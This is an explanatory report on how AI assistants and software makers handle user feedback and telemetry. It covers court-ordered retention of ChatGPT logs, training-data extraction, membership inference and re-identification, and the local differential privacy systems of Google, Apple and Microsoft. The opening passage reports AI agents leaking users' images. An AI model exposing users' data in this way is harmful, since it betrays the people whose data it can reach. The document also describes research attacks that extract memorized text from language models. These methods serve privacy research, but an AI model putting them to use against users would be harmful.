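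The images came from users who had not opted out of training. OpenAI excludes business data from training by default, so a business customer's images could have been involved only if an administrator had opted in. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, OpenAI declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people. This makes it hard to judge how much harm the leak did.

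Opting out appears to have protected people in this case, since it kept their images out of the pool that the agents could reach. But under OpenAI's rules, a user who opts out and then rates an answer may put that conversation back into the pool. Neither account of the leak connects any of the 53 images with a rating. Protections built into the training process to limit what a finished model can reveal would not have prevented the leak, because the agents had access to the images themselves.

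### Court orders

A company that stores conversations may have to give them to a court. The best-known example is a copyright case unrelated to ratings. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems, and other news organizations later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because an answer that reproduced an article would be evidence.

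In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and Temporary Chats, which do not appear in a user's history. OpenAI no longer had to save new logs under the order after that September, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case.

The next dispute was over who could read the conversations. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, but then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. It objected that almost all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. The judges relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order that restricts who may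 see the material. Most of the users probably never learned that their conversations were included.

The publishers have since accused OpenAI of keeping too little. In July 2026, they asked the court to punish the company for allegedly withholding datasets and ChatGPT logs, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers alleged in the same motion that OpenAI had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that at the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide a case without a trial.

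The publishers are complaining about the same deletion that a privacy-minded user would ask for. A court can suspend a company's promised deletion schedule, but it cannot recover text that the company never received or had already erased, so retention periods matter more than they seem to. A conversation that Anthropic stores for five years because of a thumbs-up can be demanded in any lawsuit during that time, and an assistant's maker can't know in advance what the lawsuits will be about. Under its policy, Meta answers legal requests from civil litigants as well as from law enforcement and other government authorities.

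### What a trained model can reveal

Microsoft says its models learn general relationships in language and do not memorize specific conversations. It also says that it tests and filters the models to stop them from inadvertently reproducing training data. The second statement usefully qualifies the first, because language models do memorize some of their training text.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes produced other text, and they matched much of this against large collections of web pages. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that the model had memorized word for word, spending about $200 in fees. The passages most likely came from the web text in the model's early training, so the result doesn't measure how often a model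 would reproduce user conversations. It shows that training a model to behave as an assistant can hide memorized text without removing it.

Whether feedback leaks in this way depends on how the company trains on it. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared the main methods by giving a trained model the beginning of a training example and checking whether it continued with something very close to the original. The model was much less likely to reproduce examples used for the reward model and reinforcement learning than examples used for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the text itself. But most examples it had memorized during fine-tuning stayed memorized after RLHF.

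A likely reason is that fine-tuning passes on more information than RLHF. Every word of the target text directly changes the model's weights in fine-tuning, while a rated conversation in RLHF affects the assistant only through the reward model's scores.

This evidence suggests that a reward model trained on hearts, like Han and colleagues', is one of the safer uses of feedback. Using predicted thumbs-ups to choose fine-tuning examples, as Nie and colleagues did, is riskier because the model learns to reproduce the chosen answers. Fine-tuning often counts only errors in the answer, not the prompt, which helps a little, but an answer that drafts a resignation letter will still repeat much of what the user wrote. Pappu and colleagues studied code completion, so their rates may not hold for personal conversations.

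They also tested a method that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, and it led to more reproduction of training data than RLHF did. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, it makes this quantity small:

−log σ( β [ s(y₁) − s(y₂) ] ), where s(y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

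Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy of it from before training, and β is a constant that sets how strongly π is kept close to π₀. The score s(y) measures how much more likely the answer y has become. Training widens the gap between s(y₁) and s(y₂) for every pair in the data.

That gap can also help an attacker infer what a model was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a piece of text tries to find out whether a company trained on it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack for preference data in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. The attacker measures how much more likely each answer is under the trained model than under a reference model, then compares the results for the preferred and rejected answers. A large gap suggests that the pair was in the training data. They found that models trained with DPO were more vulnerable than models trained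 with proximal policy optimization, the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The attack requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but the maker of a hosted assistant can withhold them.

How much such an attack reveals depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Suppose it flags 10% of the conversations that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If an attacker runs it on 100,000 conversations, 100 of which were used in training, it flags 10 of those and 999 others, so about 99% of its flags are wrong. But if an attacker has one particular conversation and thinks there is an even chance that the company trained on it, a flag raises that probability to 91%. This attacker might be an employer who holds a leaked document and wants to know whether a member of staff pasted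 it into an assistant.

Differential privacy limits this directly. If the set S in its definition contains every output that leads the attacker to answer "yes", the share of correct flags can be at most e^ε times the share of false ones. With 1% false flags, the limit is 2.7% correct flags at ε = 1, but at ε = 5 it exceeds 100% and so has no effect.

### Why removing names is not enough

These exposures would matter less if no one could trace the stored text back to a person, and companies try to prevent such tracing. OpenAI's overview describes Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses before training. The tool is also meant to distinguish private details from public ones such as a business's official address. Masking is worth doing because a masked phone number can't appear in a model's answer or help a thief.

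Even a very good filter misses some identifying details. Suppose it catches 99% of them, and a long conversation contains 20. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Among a million such conversations, around 180,000 would still contain an identifying detail.

The larger difficulty is that ordinary facts can identify people. A user might mention living in a town of 20,000, teaching at a school and having type 1 diabetes. If one resident in 100 is a teacher and one in 200 has the disease, and the two are unrelated, about one person in the town fits. A colleague who read the conversation would probably know who wrote it, even though it contains no name, phone number or address and each fact by itself describes many people.

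In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, mostly through her searches for local services and for people who shared her surname. While a search is only a few words long, a conversation with an assistant can run to pages, and people explain their circumstances in it because a fuller explanation gets a better answer.

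AI has also made it much cheaper to infer personal details from what people write. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of what human investigators would cost. It used hints such as local slang and the name of a type of road junction. Many of these guesses still succeeded after the comments had been through an anonymization tool, because the tool targeted obvious identifiers and left the hints in place. Current models are far stronger than those of 2023, so the risk has probably grown.

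A company could also remove the town, the job and the illness, but the details most likely to identify someone are often the ones that made the answer good or bad. A reward model can't learn whether dietary advice suited a diabetic teacher if the record no longer mentions diabetes or the school timetable. Keeping conversations separate limits how many such details a reader can put together, and Anthropic promises not to combine feedback with a user's other chats. Google adds the last 24 hours of chats, which gives a reader more details to combine.

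Removing the link to an account also has a drawback for the user, who may be unable to delete the conversation later. When people delete their Gemini activity, Google does not delete the chats that reviewers have already seen, because those are no longer connected to an account, and it may keep them for up to three years. A reader who knows the user might still recognize them from what they wrote.

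## How well did noise added on the device work in browsers and operating systems?

Local differential privacy keeps true values off a company's servers, where they could be stolen or subpoenaed. Between 2014 and 2017, Google, Apple and Microsoft put it into products with millions of users. It worked for finding the most common answers to a simple question, such as which emoji people type most, but did badly on rare answers, even with millions of reports. Google has since removed its system from Chrome.

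### How RAPPOR hid a home page

Google's RAPPOR had to count pieces of text, such as the addresses of users' home pages. Two coin flips can hide a yes or a no, but a web address has too many possible values for that method, so Erlingsson and colleagues had the browser turn the address into a row of bits and then randomize each bit.

The browser makes this row, called a Bloom filter, using hash functions, which are fixed procedures that turn any text into a random-looking number. Chrome started with a row of 128 bits, all set to 0, and used two hash functions, each giving the position of one bit to change to 1. The same address always sets the same bits, but other addresses may set them too.

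Next, the browser makes a noisy copy of the row. For each bit, it writes a 1 with probability f/2, a 0 with probability f/2, and the true bit the rest of the time. Chrome used f = 0.75, so random values replaced about three-quarters of the bits. The browser stores this copy and reuses it until the home page changes, which is called memoization.

Before each report, the browser adds fresh noise to the stored copy. It sends a 1 with probability 75% where the copy has a 1 and 50% where the copy has a 0. Without this step, it would send the same 128 bits every day, and anyone who saw them could track the browser.

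Erlingsson and colleagues give an example with a longer row of 256 bits, four hash functions and f = 0.5. Two of the four true 1s were still 1s in the stored copy. The report contained 145 ones, and nothing distinguished those two from the rest. With Chrome's settings, about one browser in seven would have both of its true 1s changed to 0 in the stored copy and would contribute nothing useful to the count.

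Someone who collects a browser's reports for years can average away the fresh noise and recover the stored copy, but the copy is itself noisy. The most that all the reports together can reveal is

ε∞ = 2h ln( (1 − f/2) / (f/2) )

where h is the number of hash functions. Each address sets up to h bits, so the rows for two addresses can differ in up to 2h places. A stored bit is right with probability 1 − f/2 and wrong with probability f/2, and each place where the rows differ can shift the odds between the two addresses by the ratio of these probabilities. With Chrome's h = 2 and f = 0.75, the ratio is 0.625/0.375, or 5/3, so ε∞ = 4 ln(5/3), which is about 2.04. However many reports someone collects, they can raise the odds of one home page over another by a factor of at most 7.7.

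A single report reveals less, because it also contains the fresh noise. Its loss is

ε₁ = h ln( a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) )

where a is the chance that the report has a 1 where the true row has a 1, and b is the chance that it has a 1 where the true row has a 0. In Chrome, a was 65.6% and b was 59.4%, which gives a loss of about 0.53, or a factor of 1.7.

The lifetime limit applies only to a value that doesn't change. If a browser reported its user's age in days, it would make a new noisy copy every day, and the copies together would eventually reveal the age. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest stopping after a certain number of reports or adding more noise to each one. People who use Chrome on several devices also reveal more than the limit, since each device makes its own noisy copy.

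### What Google could read from the reports

Google had to identify popular home pages from bits that were mostly noise. A bit appears as a 1 in 59.4% of reports if nobody's home page sets it, and in 65.6% if everybody's does. If 1% of users have a particular home page, its bits appear as 1s about 0.06 percentage points more often than if nobody had it.

Chrome divided users into 32 groups with different hash functions, so that two addresses with the same bits in one group would usually have different bits in another. For each bit in each group, Google estimated how many users had truly set it:

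t = (c − bN) / (a − b)

where c is the number of 1s received and N the number of reports from the group. It then took a list of candidate addresses, worked out which bits each would set, and used regression to find the addresses that best explained the estimates. An address had to pass a statistical test to count as present, and the test became stricter as the list of candidates grew. Google could detect only addresses that it had thought to put on the list, although it could also check old reports against a new list without any further loss of privacy.

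Erlingsson and colleagues calculate how many reports this kind of counting requires in the easiest case, where every possible value has its own bit and each user reports once. At ε = ln 3, the typical error in a count is about 2√N for N reports. To stand out clearly among many candidates, a value needs a true count of about five times that error:

| Share of users with the value | Reports needed | True count | Typical error |
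|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 billion | 1 million | 200,000 |

Detecting a value that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many reports, because the true count grows in proportion to the number of reports, N, while the error grows only with √N. Detecting a value held by a share s of users takes about 100/s² reports. A company can therefore detect at most about √N/10 different values, or 1,000 from 100 million reports, and it reaches that limit only if all the values are equally common.

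The full system with hashing does worse than this. In a simulation with a million reports, it detected 47 strings, two of which nobody had reported. It found every string that more than about 1% of users had, and it estimated a count of 48,803 for the most common one, close to the true 49,884. In a harder test on 10,133 Windows computers, the analysis identified ten programs from about 187,000 reports of what was running, including a malicious one called BADAPPLE.COM. The estimated count for BADAPPLE.COM was 4,860, with a typical error of 1,212. This estimate was good enough to show that the program was widespread, but it was not precise.

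In Chrome, about 14 million users a day sent reports about their home pages. Erlingsson and colleagues estimated that a home page could be detected if at least 0.1% of them, or about 14,000 users, had it. This may be too optimistic, because with Chrome's noise settings, a single day's reports would give a typical error of about 21,000 per count. Adding more days would reduce the error, but the noise in the stored copies would remain.

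The analysis detected at most 43 of 8,616 candidate addresses (under 0.5%). These accounted for about 85% of users' home pages, and 31 of them were pages Google had not expected. The analysis could find the most widespread hijackers, but it would have missed one that had hijacked 5,000 browsers.

Google's engineers could get more from data with few reports by adding less noise, so the measurements with the fewest participants could have the weakest privacy protection. The list of RAPPOR measurements in Chromium (2015), the open-source project behind Chrome, includes a reduced noise level for data with fewer than 500,000 reports a day. It lowers the noise parameter f from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the lifetime privacy loss from about 4.4 to 7.8 with two hash functions. Engineers needed approval from Chrome's privacy and RAPPOR teams to use it.

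### How Apple counts emoji and finds new words

Apple's method also uses hashing, but with many more hash functions. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explains how the company counts emoji among users who have agreed to share analytics. When someone types an emoji, the phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random and uses it to assign the emoji to one of 1,024 positions. It writes a row of bits with a 1 at that position and 0s elsewhere, then flips each bit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1). At Apple's ε = 4, that probability is about 12%, so a report usually contains around 120 false 1s. The phone sends the row and the number of the hash function.

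Apple's server adds up the rows for each hash function and corrects the totals for the expected flips. To count an emoji, it looks up that emoji's position under every hash function and averages the totals at those positions. Two emoji that share a position under one function will rarely share one under another, so averaging removes most of the error from shared positions. Apple calls the table of totals a sketch because it summarizes the data in much less space than a full list.

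Unlike RAPPOR, this system has no stored noisy answer. The phone randomizes every event separately, and Apple limits how many reports it sends for each feature. The server discards internet addresses and any links between records, so that Apple cannot tell whether two reports came from the same person. Users have to trust Apple to do this, because the losses from separate reports add up. (Researchers have criticized the resulting budgets as too large.)

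For websites, Apple reduced the report to one noisy bit. The device first applies a Hadamard transform, which turns the single 1 in the original row into a pattern of +1s and −1s across the whole row. Each entry then carries a little information about where the 1 was, while a random bit from the original row would be nearly useless because almost all of its bits are 0. The device picks one entry at random, flips its sign with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), and sends it with its position and the number of the hash function. The server adds up all the reports and then reverses the transform.

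The longer technical version of *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, by Apple's Differential Privacy Team, gives the settings and formulas for the error. For a million reports, they work out roughly as follows:

| What Apple counts | Values on the list | Noisy bits per report | ε per report | Typical error in a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 2,600 | 1,024 | 4 | 430 |
| Types of health data that people track | Not given | 256 | 2 | 970 |
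| Websites where people want videos to play automatically | 250,000 | 1,024 | 8 | 140 |
| Websites that use a lot of energy or memory | 250,000 | 1 | 4 | 1,040 |

An emoji that makes up 1% of a million reports has a true count of 10,000, which Apple can measure to within a few percent. If people used all 2,600 emoji equally, each would have a count of about 385, which is less than the typical error. The list of websites is much longer, so the average site would appear only four times in a million reports, while the typical error would be more than 1,000. Even with 100 million reports, the typical error would be over 10,000, and a site's count would have to be several times as large to stand out.

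Apple got useful results about common values. It found different favourite emoji on English and French keyboards and used the data to improve its emoji suggestions. Among sites that used a lot of energy or memory, video, shopping and news sites were the most common. The most popular types of health data included sleep, heart rate and reproductive health. The health reports contain only the type of data, but even that can be sensitive, because someone who tracks blood glucose may have diabetes. Apple can't check any of its estimates against the true counts, because it never received them.

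New words were harder to find, because Apple had no list to check against. A ten-letter word in lower case has 26¹⁰ possible spellings, or about 141 trillion. Checking them all would take too long and would turn up many words that nobody had typed. Apple instead had the phone send each word twice, once whole and once as a short fragment.

In Apple's example, a user types "Despacito". The phone might choose the fragment "sp" and attach a number from 0 to 255, such as 97, calculated from the whole word. It adds noise to the fragment and the whole word, then sends them with the fragment's place in the word. The server finds the most common fragments for each place and joins those with the same number into candidate words, since fragments of the same word always have the same number. It then uses the noisy reports of whole words to estimate how many people typed each candidate. The total privacy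 budget was 8, with 6 for the fragment and 2 for the word.

Apple used the method to find abbreviations such as "wyd", slang such as "bruh" and names in the news such as "Mayweather". It also found "lov", "th" and "kno", which showed that people were tapping the wrong suggestion above the keyboard and getting a space instead of their last letter. Apple could detect this fault in its product without reading anyone's messages, but only because many people had made the same short mistakes.

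### One bit about each app in Windows

Microsoft wanted to know how long people spent in each app. RAPPOR was unsuitable because usage times change a little every day. If a device stored a separate noisy answer for every possible number of seconds, it would send a new random answer almost every day for someone who used an app for about an hour daily, and averaging those answers would reveal roughly how long they used it.

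The system that Microsoft built is the subject of Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*. Each device sends a single bit for each app. If x is the time spent in the app and m is the maximum possible, the bit is 1 with probability

1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

At Microsoft's setting of ε = 1, the chance of sending a 1 is 27% for someone who never opened the app and 73% for someone who used it the whole time. One bit reveals little about one person, but the share of 1s rises steadily with average use. Windows collected the data every six hours, so if 30% of the bits were 1, Microsoft would estimate that people had used the app for an average of about 24 minutes in that period.

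To protect people over time, the device rounds the usage before choosing the bit. In the coarsest version, it rounds to either zero or the maximum. Each device picks its own random threshold once and keeps it. With six-hour periods, a device whose threshold is two hours rounds 90 minutes down to zero and three hours up to six. About one in six devices would round one hour of use up to six hours, and the rest would round it down to zero, so the average over many people is still right. Ding and colleagues prove that the rounding does not worsen their error bound.

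The device then needs to store only two bits, one for each rounded value, and small daily changes usually leave the same bit in use. This also solves the problem of age in days, because the device switches from one stored bit to the other at most once in a lifetime, on a day that depends on its secret threshold.

A change from one stored bit to the other would still show that someone's usage had changed, so Windows flipped the stored bit with 20% probability each time before sending it. Ding and colleagues put the resulting privacy loss from one collection at no more than 0.686 for a single app and 1.672 for all apps together. The second limit holds however many apps there are, because nobody can spend more than six hours in apps during a six-hour period.

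The long-term guarantee is weaker, because it hides differences only between people whose rounded usage changes on the same days. Ding and colleagues examined 31 days of data on two apps from three million users. For each app, over two million people stayed at one rounded value all month, so they were well hidden among each other. But between 1% and 5% had a pattern that at most one other person shared. Microsoft could tell that these people used the app irregularly, but would still be unsure how long they used it.

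The estimated averages were fairly accurate. In 3,000 repeated tests on the same data, the one-bit method had smaller errors than the standard method of adding random noise to each person's usage time. With Microsoft's settings and three million users, the error formula guarantees a 95% chance that the estimated average for a six-hour period is within about a minute of the true average. That is accurate enough for an app that people use for 20 minutes on average. But if only 1% of people use an app, for an hour each, the average across all users is 36 seconds, which the noise can hide completely.

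Estimating how usage varies from person to person takes more data than estimating the average. Ding and colleagues also designed a method that divides usage times into ranges and estimates the share of people in each. With 32 ranges, three million users and ε = 1, their formula guarantees with 95% probability that every estimate is within about 1.5 percentage points of the true share if each device reports on all the ranges. If each device reports on only one range, which gives the strongest protection over time, the margin widens to nearly nine points. Microsoft put only the method for averages into Windows.

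### What the companies use now

Chrome's engineers gradually replaced RAPPOR with more direct measurements. Chromium's *[tab_under] Log RAPPOR for the opener URL* described RAPPOR as a way to get "decent insight" until the engineers could use UKM (URL-Keyed Metrics), which links usage statistics to web addresses. In July 2018, Kochi's *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* dropped the RAPPOR reports on two outdated web features because Chrome was by then using UKM for them. Other RAPPOR measurements disappeared in Chrome version 64. A later change, Chromium's *Remove Rappor docs*, deleted the documentation because RAPPOR "no longer exists in Chromium".

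Noise isn't the stated reason in these notes. But engineers who want to know which websites use a feature often need data about rare sites, which RAPPOR was worst at providing.

To protect users' privacy, Chrome now relies mainly on settings, separate identifiers and rules about what Google keeps. According to Google's *How Chrome keeps your usage statistics and crash reports private*, the browser sends usage statistics by default, with a random identifier not tied to the user's personal information. If the user is signed in, the statistics may include their age and gender. Chrome sends data about the sites people visit only if they also turn on a second setting, and Google discards addresses it doesn't already know. Discarding them removes some of the rare values that RAPPOR's noise would have hidden, but only after Google has received them. The page doesn't mention adding noise on the device.

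Google has also been working on a newer approach. Chromium's code contains a service for de-identified web analytics that uses encryption and a library for confidential computing, in which special hardware is meant to prevent even the server's operator from reading the data. Chromium's *Generalize PrivateMetricsReportingService for PUMA* extended the reporting software to a second system. A related feature, Private Metrics, was off by default in a version of the code (Chromium, 2025).

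Apple kept its system. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, which was online in February 2022, lists typing and emoji suggestions, Safari and health data among the system's uses. The overview says that Apple limits each use to one or two reports a day and keeps the data for at most 18 months. According to MacStories, Apple has since begun using noisy reports from devices to improve its AI features also.

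Microsoft introduced its system in the Windows 10 Fall Creators Update, starting with people who test early versions of Windows. It is unclear whether Windows still uses it.

### What this means for feedback on AI models

A thumbs rating is well suited to noise added on the device because it has only two possible values and a popular assistant has millions of users. A company could also offer a short menu of complaints, such as "too long" or "factually wrong", and count how often people choose each one.

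The list grows quickly when the company wants to know which kinds of answers people dislike. With two ratings, 50 topics and 20 languages, there are 2,000 combinations. If they were equally common, each would make up 0.05% of reports, and detecting one at ε = ln 3 would take about 400 million reports. In practice some combinations would be much more common, so the company would learn about English speakers asking for coding help long before it learned about Icelandic speakers asking about medicines.

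Users' own words are much harder to collect with noise added on the device. Apple could reconstruct "Despacito" because huge numbers of people typed it and it has only nine letters. If one user in a million made the same complaint in the same words, detecting it would take about 100 trillion reports, even if the company had guessed the wording. A full conversation is usually unique, so enough noise to hide it also keeps the company from learning what was wrong with the answer.

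## Were the telemetry systems' privacy budgets too large?

Apple's budgets were too large to protect users from Apple itself over months or years, though local differential privacy is meant to provide that protection. The budgets renewed every day with no lifetime limit, and for some kinds of data even one day's budget was high. Users therefore depended mostly on Apple's promise to discard anything that linked their reports together. Apple may well have kept that promise, but users had no way to check.

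### What a budget lets an observer learn

It is easiest to judge ε by how far it lets someone's beliefs change. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability p that some fact about a person is true. One release with budget ε can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so afterwards the probability is at most

p·e^ε / (1 − p + p·e^ε)

| ε | The odds grow by a factor of at most | A 1% chance becomes at most | A one-in-a-million chance becomes at most |
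|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 7.4 in a million |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 55 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.99% | 55% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.999% | 90% |

*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) reports a common view among researchers that ε should not usually exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. At an ε of 16, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A system with a large ε may still reveal much less than the guarantee allows, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

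### What the researchers found in macOS

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use local differential privacy, but did not publish its privacy budgets. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the software. (Korolova had helped design Google's RAPPOR.) They decompiled the code, traced the noise-adding program as it ran, and read its database, its settings files and the reports it prepared for Apple. They typed emoji and misspelled words to create new records, and changed the settings to see which controlled the noise.

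The Mac added noise to each emoji or new word and stored the result. Every 18 hours it chose some of the stored records to send. Each kind of data had its own allowance of records, which the Mac topped up once a day. These are the figures for the four uses that Apple had first announced:

| Use | Privacy loss per record | Records added to the allowance each day | Loss permitted per day |
|---|---|---|---|
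| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep links (links to a page inside an app) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Deep links didn't seem to work on the Mac yet, so the privacy loss there was at most 6 a day. They did work on iPhones running iOS 10.1.1, but the allowance for new words was only one a day, which made the daily total 14.

Unused allowance carried over to later days. If someone typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages, the Mac would send ten records on each of the next two days, and that person's privacy loss from emoji would be 10 a day instead of 1. Tang and colleagues found no lifetime limit, so the total permitted loss after a year was 5,840.

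The noise also covered only the emoji or word. Each report included the feature and the language without noise, so a report marked as Russian revealed that someone used a Russian keyboard, whichever emoji they had typed.

As a safeguard, if anyone changed the settings to allow a privacy loss of more than 2 per record, Apple's software reset the limit to 1 and put those records last in the queue. But Apple could raise the limits itself in an update. In a test version of iOS 11, the permitted daily loss was at least 29 higher than before, because Apple had increased the emoji allowance and added two measurements of web browsing.

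Apple did not disclose the privacy budgets in its developer documents or on the screen asking users to take part. Tang and colleagues argued that this removed one of the main advantages of differential privacy, that people can decide whether to take part based on a stated level of risk. They asked Apple to publish its code and let users choose their own rate of privacy loss.

That December, Apple published its privacy budgets for each report. The privacy blogger Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, converted these into daily budgets, which range from 2 for types of health data to 16 each for new words and for websites where people want videos to play automatically. The Apple uses on his list total 54 a day.

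Microsoft published an ε of 1.672 for Windows, but that covers only six hours. It adds up to about 6.7 a day, slightly more than Tang and colleagues found on the Mac, although Windows also reused stored answers. Google did set a lifetime limit for Chrome of 8 or 9, with an ε of 2 in most cases, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*.

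### Apple's reply

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called a budget of 14 a day "relatively pointless", as 9to5Mac reported. He gave the example of someone with a one-in-a-million medical condition who uploads data from Apple's Health app. Apple's analysts could be 50% sure that the person had the condition after one day, and virtually certain after two.

His arithmetic is correct if the whole loss of 14 applies to one fact. But the 14 covered words, emoji, lookup hints and deep links, not health data. In the version of macOS that Tang and colleagues studied, health data had a separate allowance of two records a week, with a loss of 1 each. At that rate, the limit would reach 50% after about seven weeks.

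Apple similarly objected that the researchers had added up the losses from different kinds of data as if Apple could connect them, and said it was not sure how anyone could meaningfully connect emoji with health records. The sum limits what all the reports together can reveal about a person, but it usually overstates what they reveal about one fact. Someone's emoji are poor evidence of whether they have diabetes, but a pregnancy might affect a person's emoji, the websites they visit and the health data they track. Apple's objection also doesn't apply to repeated reports of the same kind, and the daily renewal allowed an unlimited number of those.

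Apple conceded in its overview that many observations from one user could in theory reveal that user's activity. It defended collecting repeated reports by saying that it discarded identifiers and did not build profiles of people over time.

The researchers answered that this still requires users to trust Apple. Gadotti and colleagues go further, arguing that if Apple does remove all identifiers, the noise is mostly unnecessary, because Apple could collect the true emoji without identifiers. This argument is reasonable for emoji but less convincing for websites, since the address of a small family website can identify a visitor by itself.

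### How much an attacker could learn in practice

Another defence of large budgets is that ε describes the worst case, and the risk from a single report can be much lower. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that someone typed a particular emoji, and then sees their report at Apple's ε of 4. The guarantee allows the odds to rise by a factor of up to 55, which would turn the 1% into 36%. But because of the noise, about one in eight of the other emoji would fit the report equally well. If the other 99% is spread over many emoji, a report that fits raises the odds by a factor of about 7.4, and the 1% becomes about 7%. The full factor of 55 matters when the observer has already narrowed the choice to two emoji.

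Many reports from the same person reveal much more. Gadotti and colleagues tested what Apple could learn if it kept one user's reports together. In their attack, the attacker sorts emoji into groups, called pools, and tries to find the pool the user chooses from most often, rather than recover individual emoji. For each pool, the attacker calculates how probable the noisy reports would be if that pool were the user's favourite, averaging over how often the user might choose from any of the pools and how strongly they might prefer one. The attacker guesses the pool with the highest result and estimates how likely the guess is to be right.

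The main test simulated 150,000 users who each sent one report a day at ε = 4. The pools were six skin tones, with 228 emoji each. The attacker knew roughly how popular each emoji was, which Apple could estimate from a million other noisy reports. The attack identified the right pool for 29% of users after a week and 64% after six months, compared with 17% for random guessing. After three months, it was right for all of the 5% of users with the highest-confidence results. Without the popularity estimates, it was right for only 31% of users after six months.

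The attack worked better on websites, where Apple's ε was 8. The pools were five political groups of news sites, 60 sites in all. After three months, the attack was right 91% of the time about users who made a fifth of their visits to news sites and strongly favoured one group, but only 40% of the time about those who read a wide range. Averaged over all confidence thresholds, its success rate was 96%, compared with 99% for an attacker who saw the true browsing records, so by then the noise was protecting very few of the simulated users.

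Gadotti and colleagues also tried the attack on real Twitter users' emoji after adding Apple's noise to them. After only a week of reports, the attack found the favourite skin tone of more than half the users who had typed at least one emoji that comes in different tones. For the fifth of users with the highest-confidence guesses, 61% of the guesses were right after a week and 82.5% after six months.

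These results do not show how many iPhone users were at risk. The simulated users were as likely to have strong preferences as weak ones, while few of the Twitter users both strongly preferred one skin tone and often used emoji with skin tones. The attack also requires linking reports to one person, which Apple says it cannot do. But a company that has always discarded the links could start keeping them for one user, who would have no way to notice.

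The attack also shows that adding up budgets is a poor way to measure practical risk. Six months of emoji reports add up to ε = 720. That total would allow an attacker's odds to grow by a factor with more than 300 digits, yet the attack still guessed wrong for about a third of the simulated users.

### Mixing many people's reports

Apple's best defence comes from the shuffle model, which mathematicians had not yet worked out in 2017. In this model, each device adds noise to its report, encrypts it and sends it to an intermediary called a shuffler. The shuffler, which can't read the reports, puts them in random order and passes them to the company, which decrypts them but can't tell who sent which.

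If n people each send a report with a local budget of ε_L, the shuffled reports satisfy central differential privacy with a budget of about

ε = ln( 1 + 4(e^(ε_L) − 1) · √(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^(ε_L) + 1) · n) )

This leaves out a term that is negligible when n is large. δ is the small extra allowance in the looser version of the definition. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) describes this result as the state of the art when each person sends one message. The theorem applies only if ε_L is at most ln(n/(8 ln(2/δ)) − 1), and gives no improvement above that.

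For a million emoji reports at ε_L = 4, with δ set at one in 100 million, the formula gives an ε of about 0.17. Apart from the allowance δ, a 1% belief could then rise only to about 1.2%. For the same number of website reports at ε_L = 8, with the same δ, ε is just under 0.9. With only 1,000 emoji reports, the theorem's condition isn't met, so the budget stays at 4. At a local budget of 16, the theorem applies only if there are at least about 1.4 billion reports.

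Apple could not have cited this proof when it replied to its critics. The first general theorem, in *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018), gives a limit of more than 100,000 for the same million emoji reports. That is useless, because the limit is already 4 without shuffling. *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) gave a much better analysis for local budgets above 1. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, all at Apple, improved it again in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2022).

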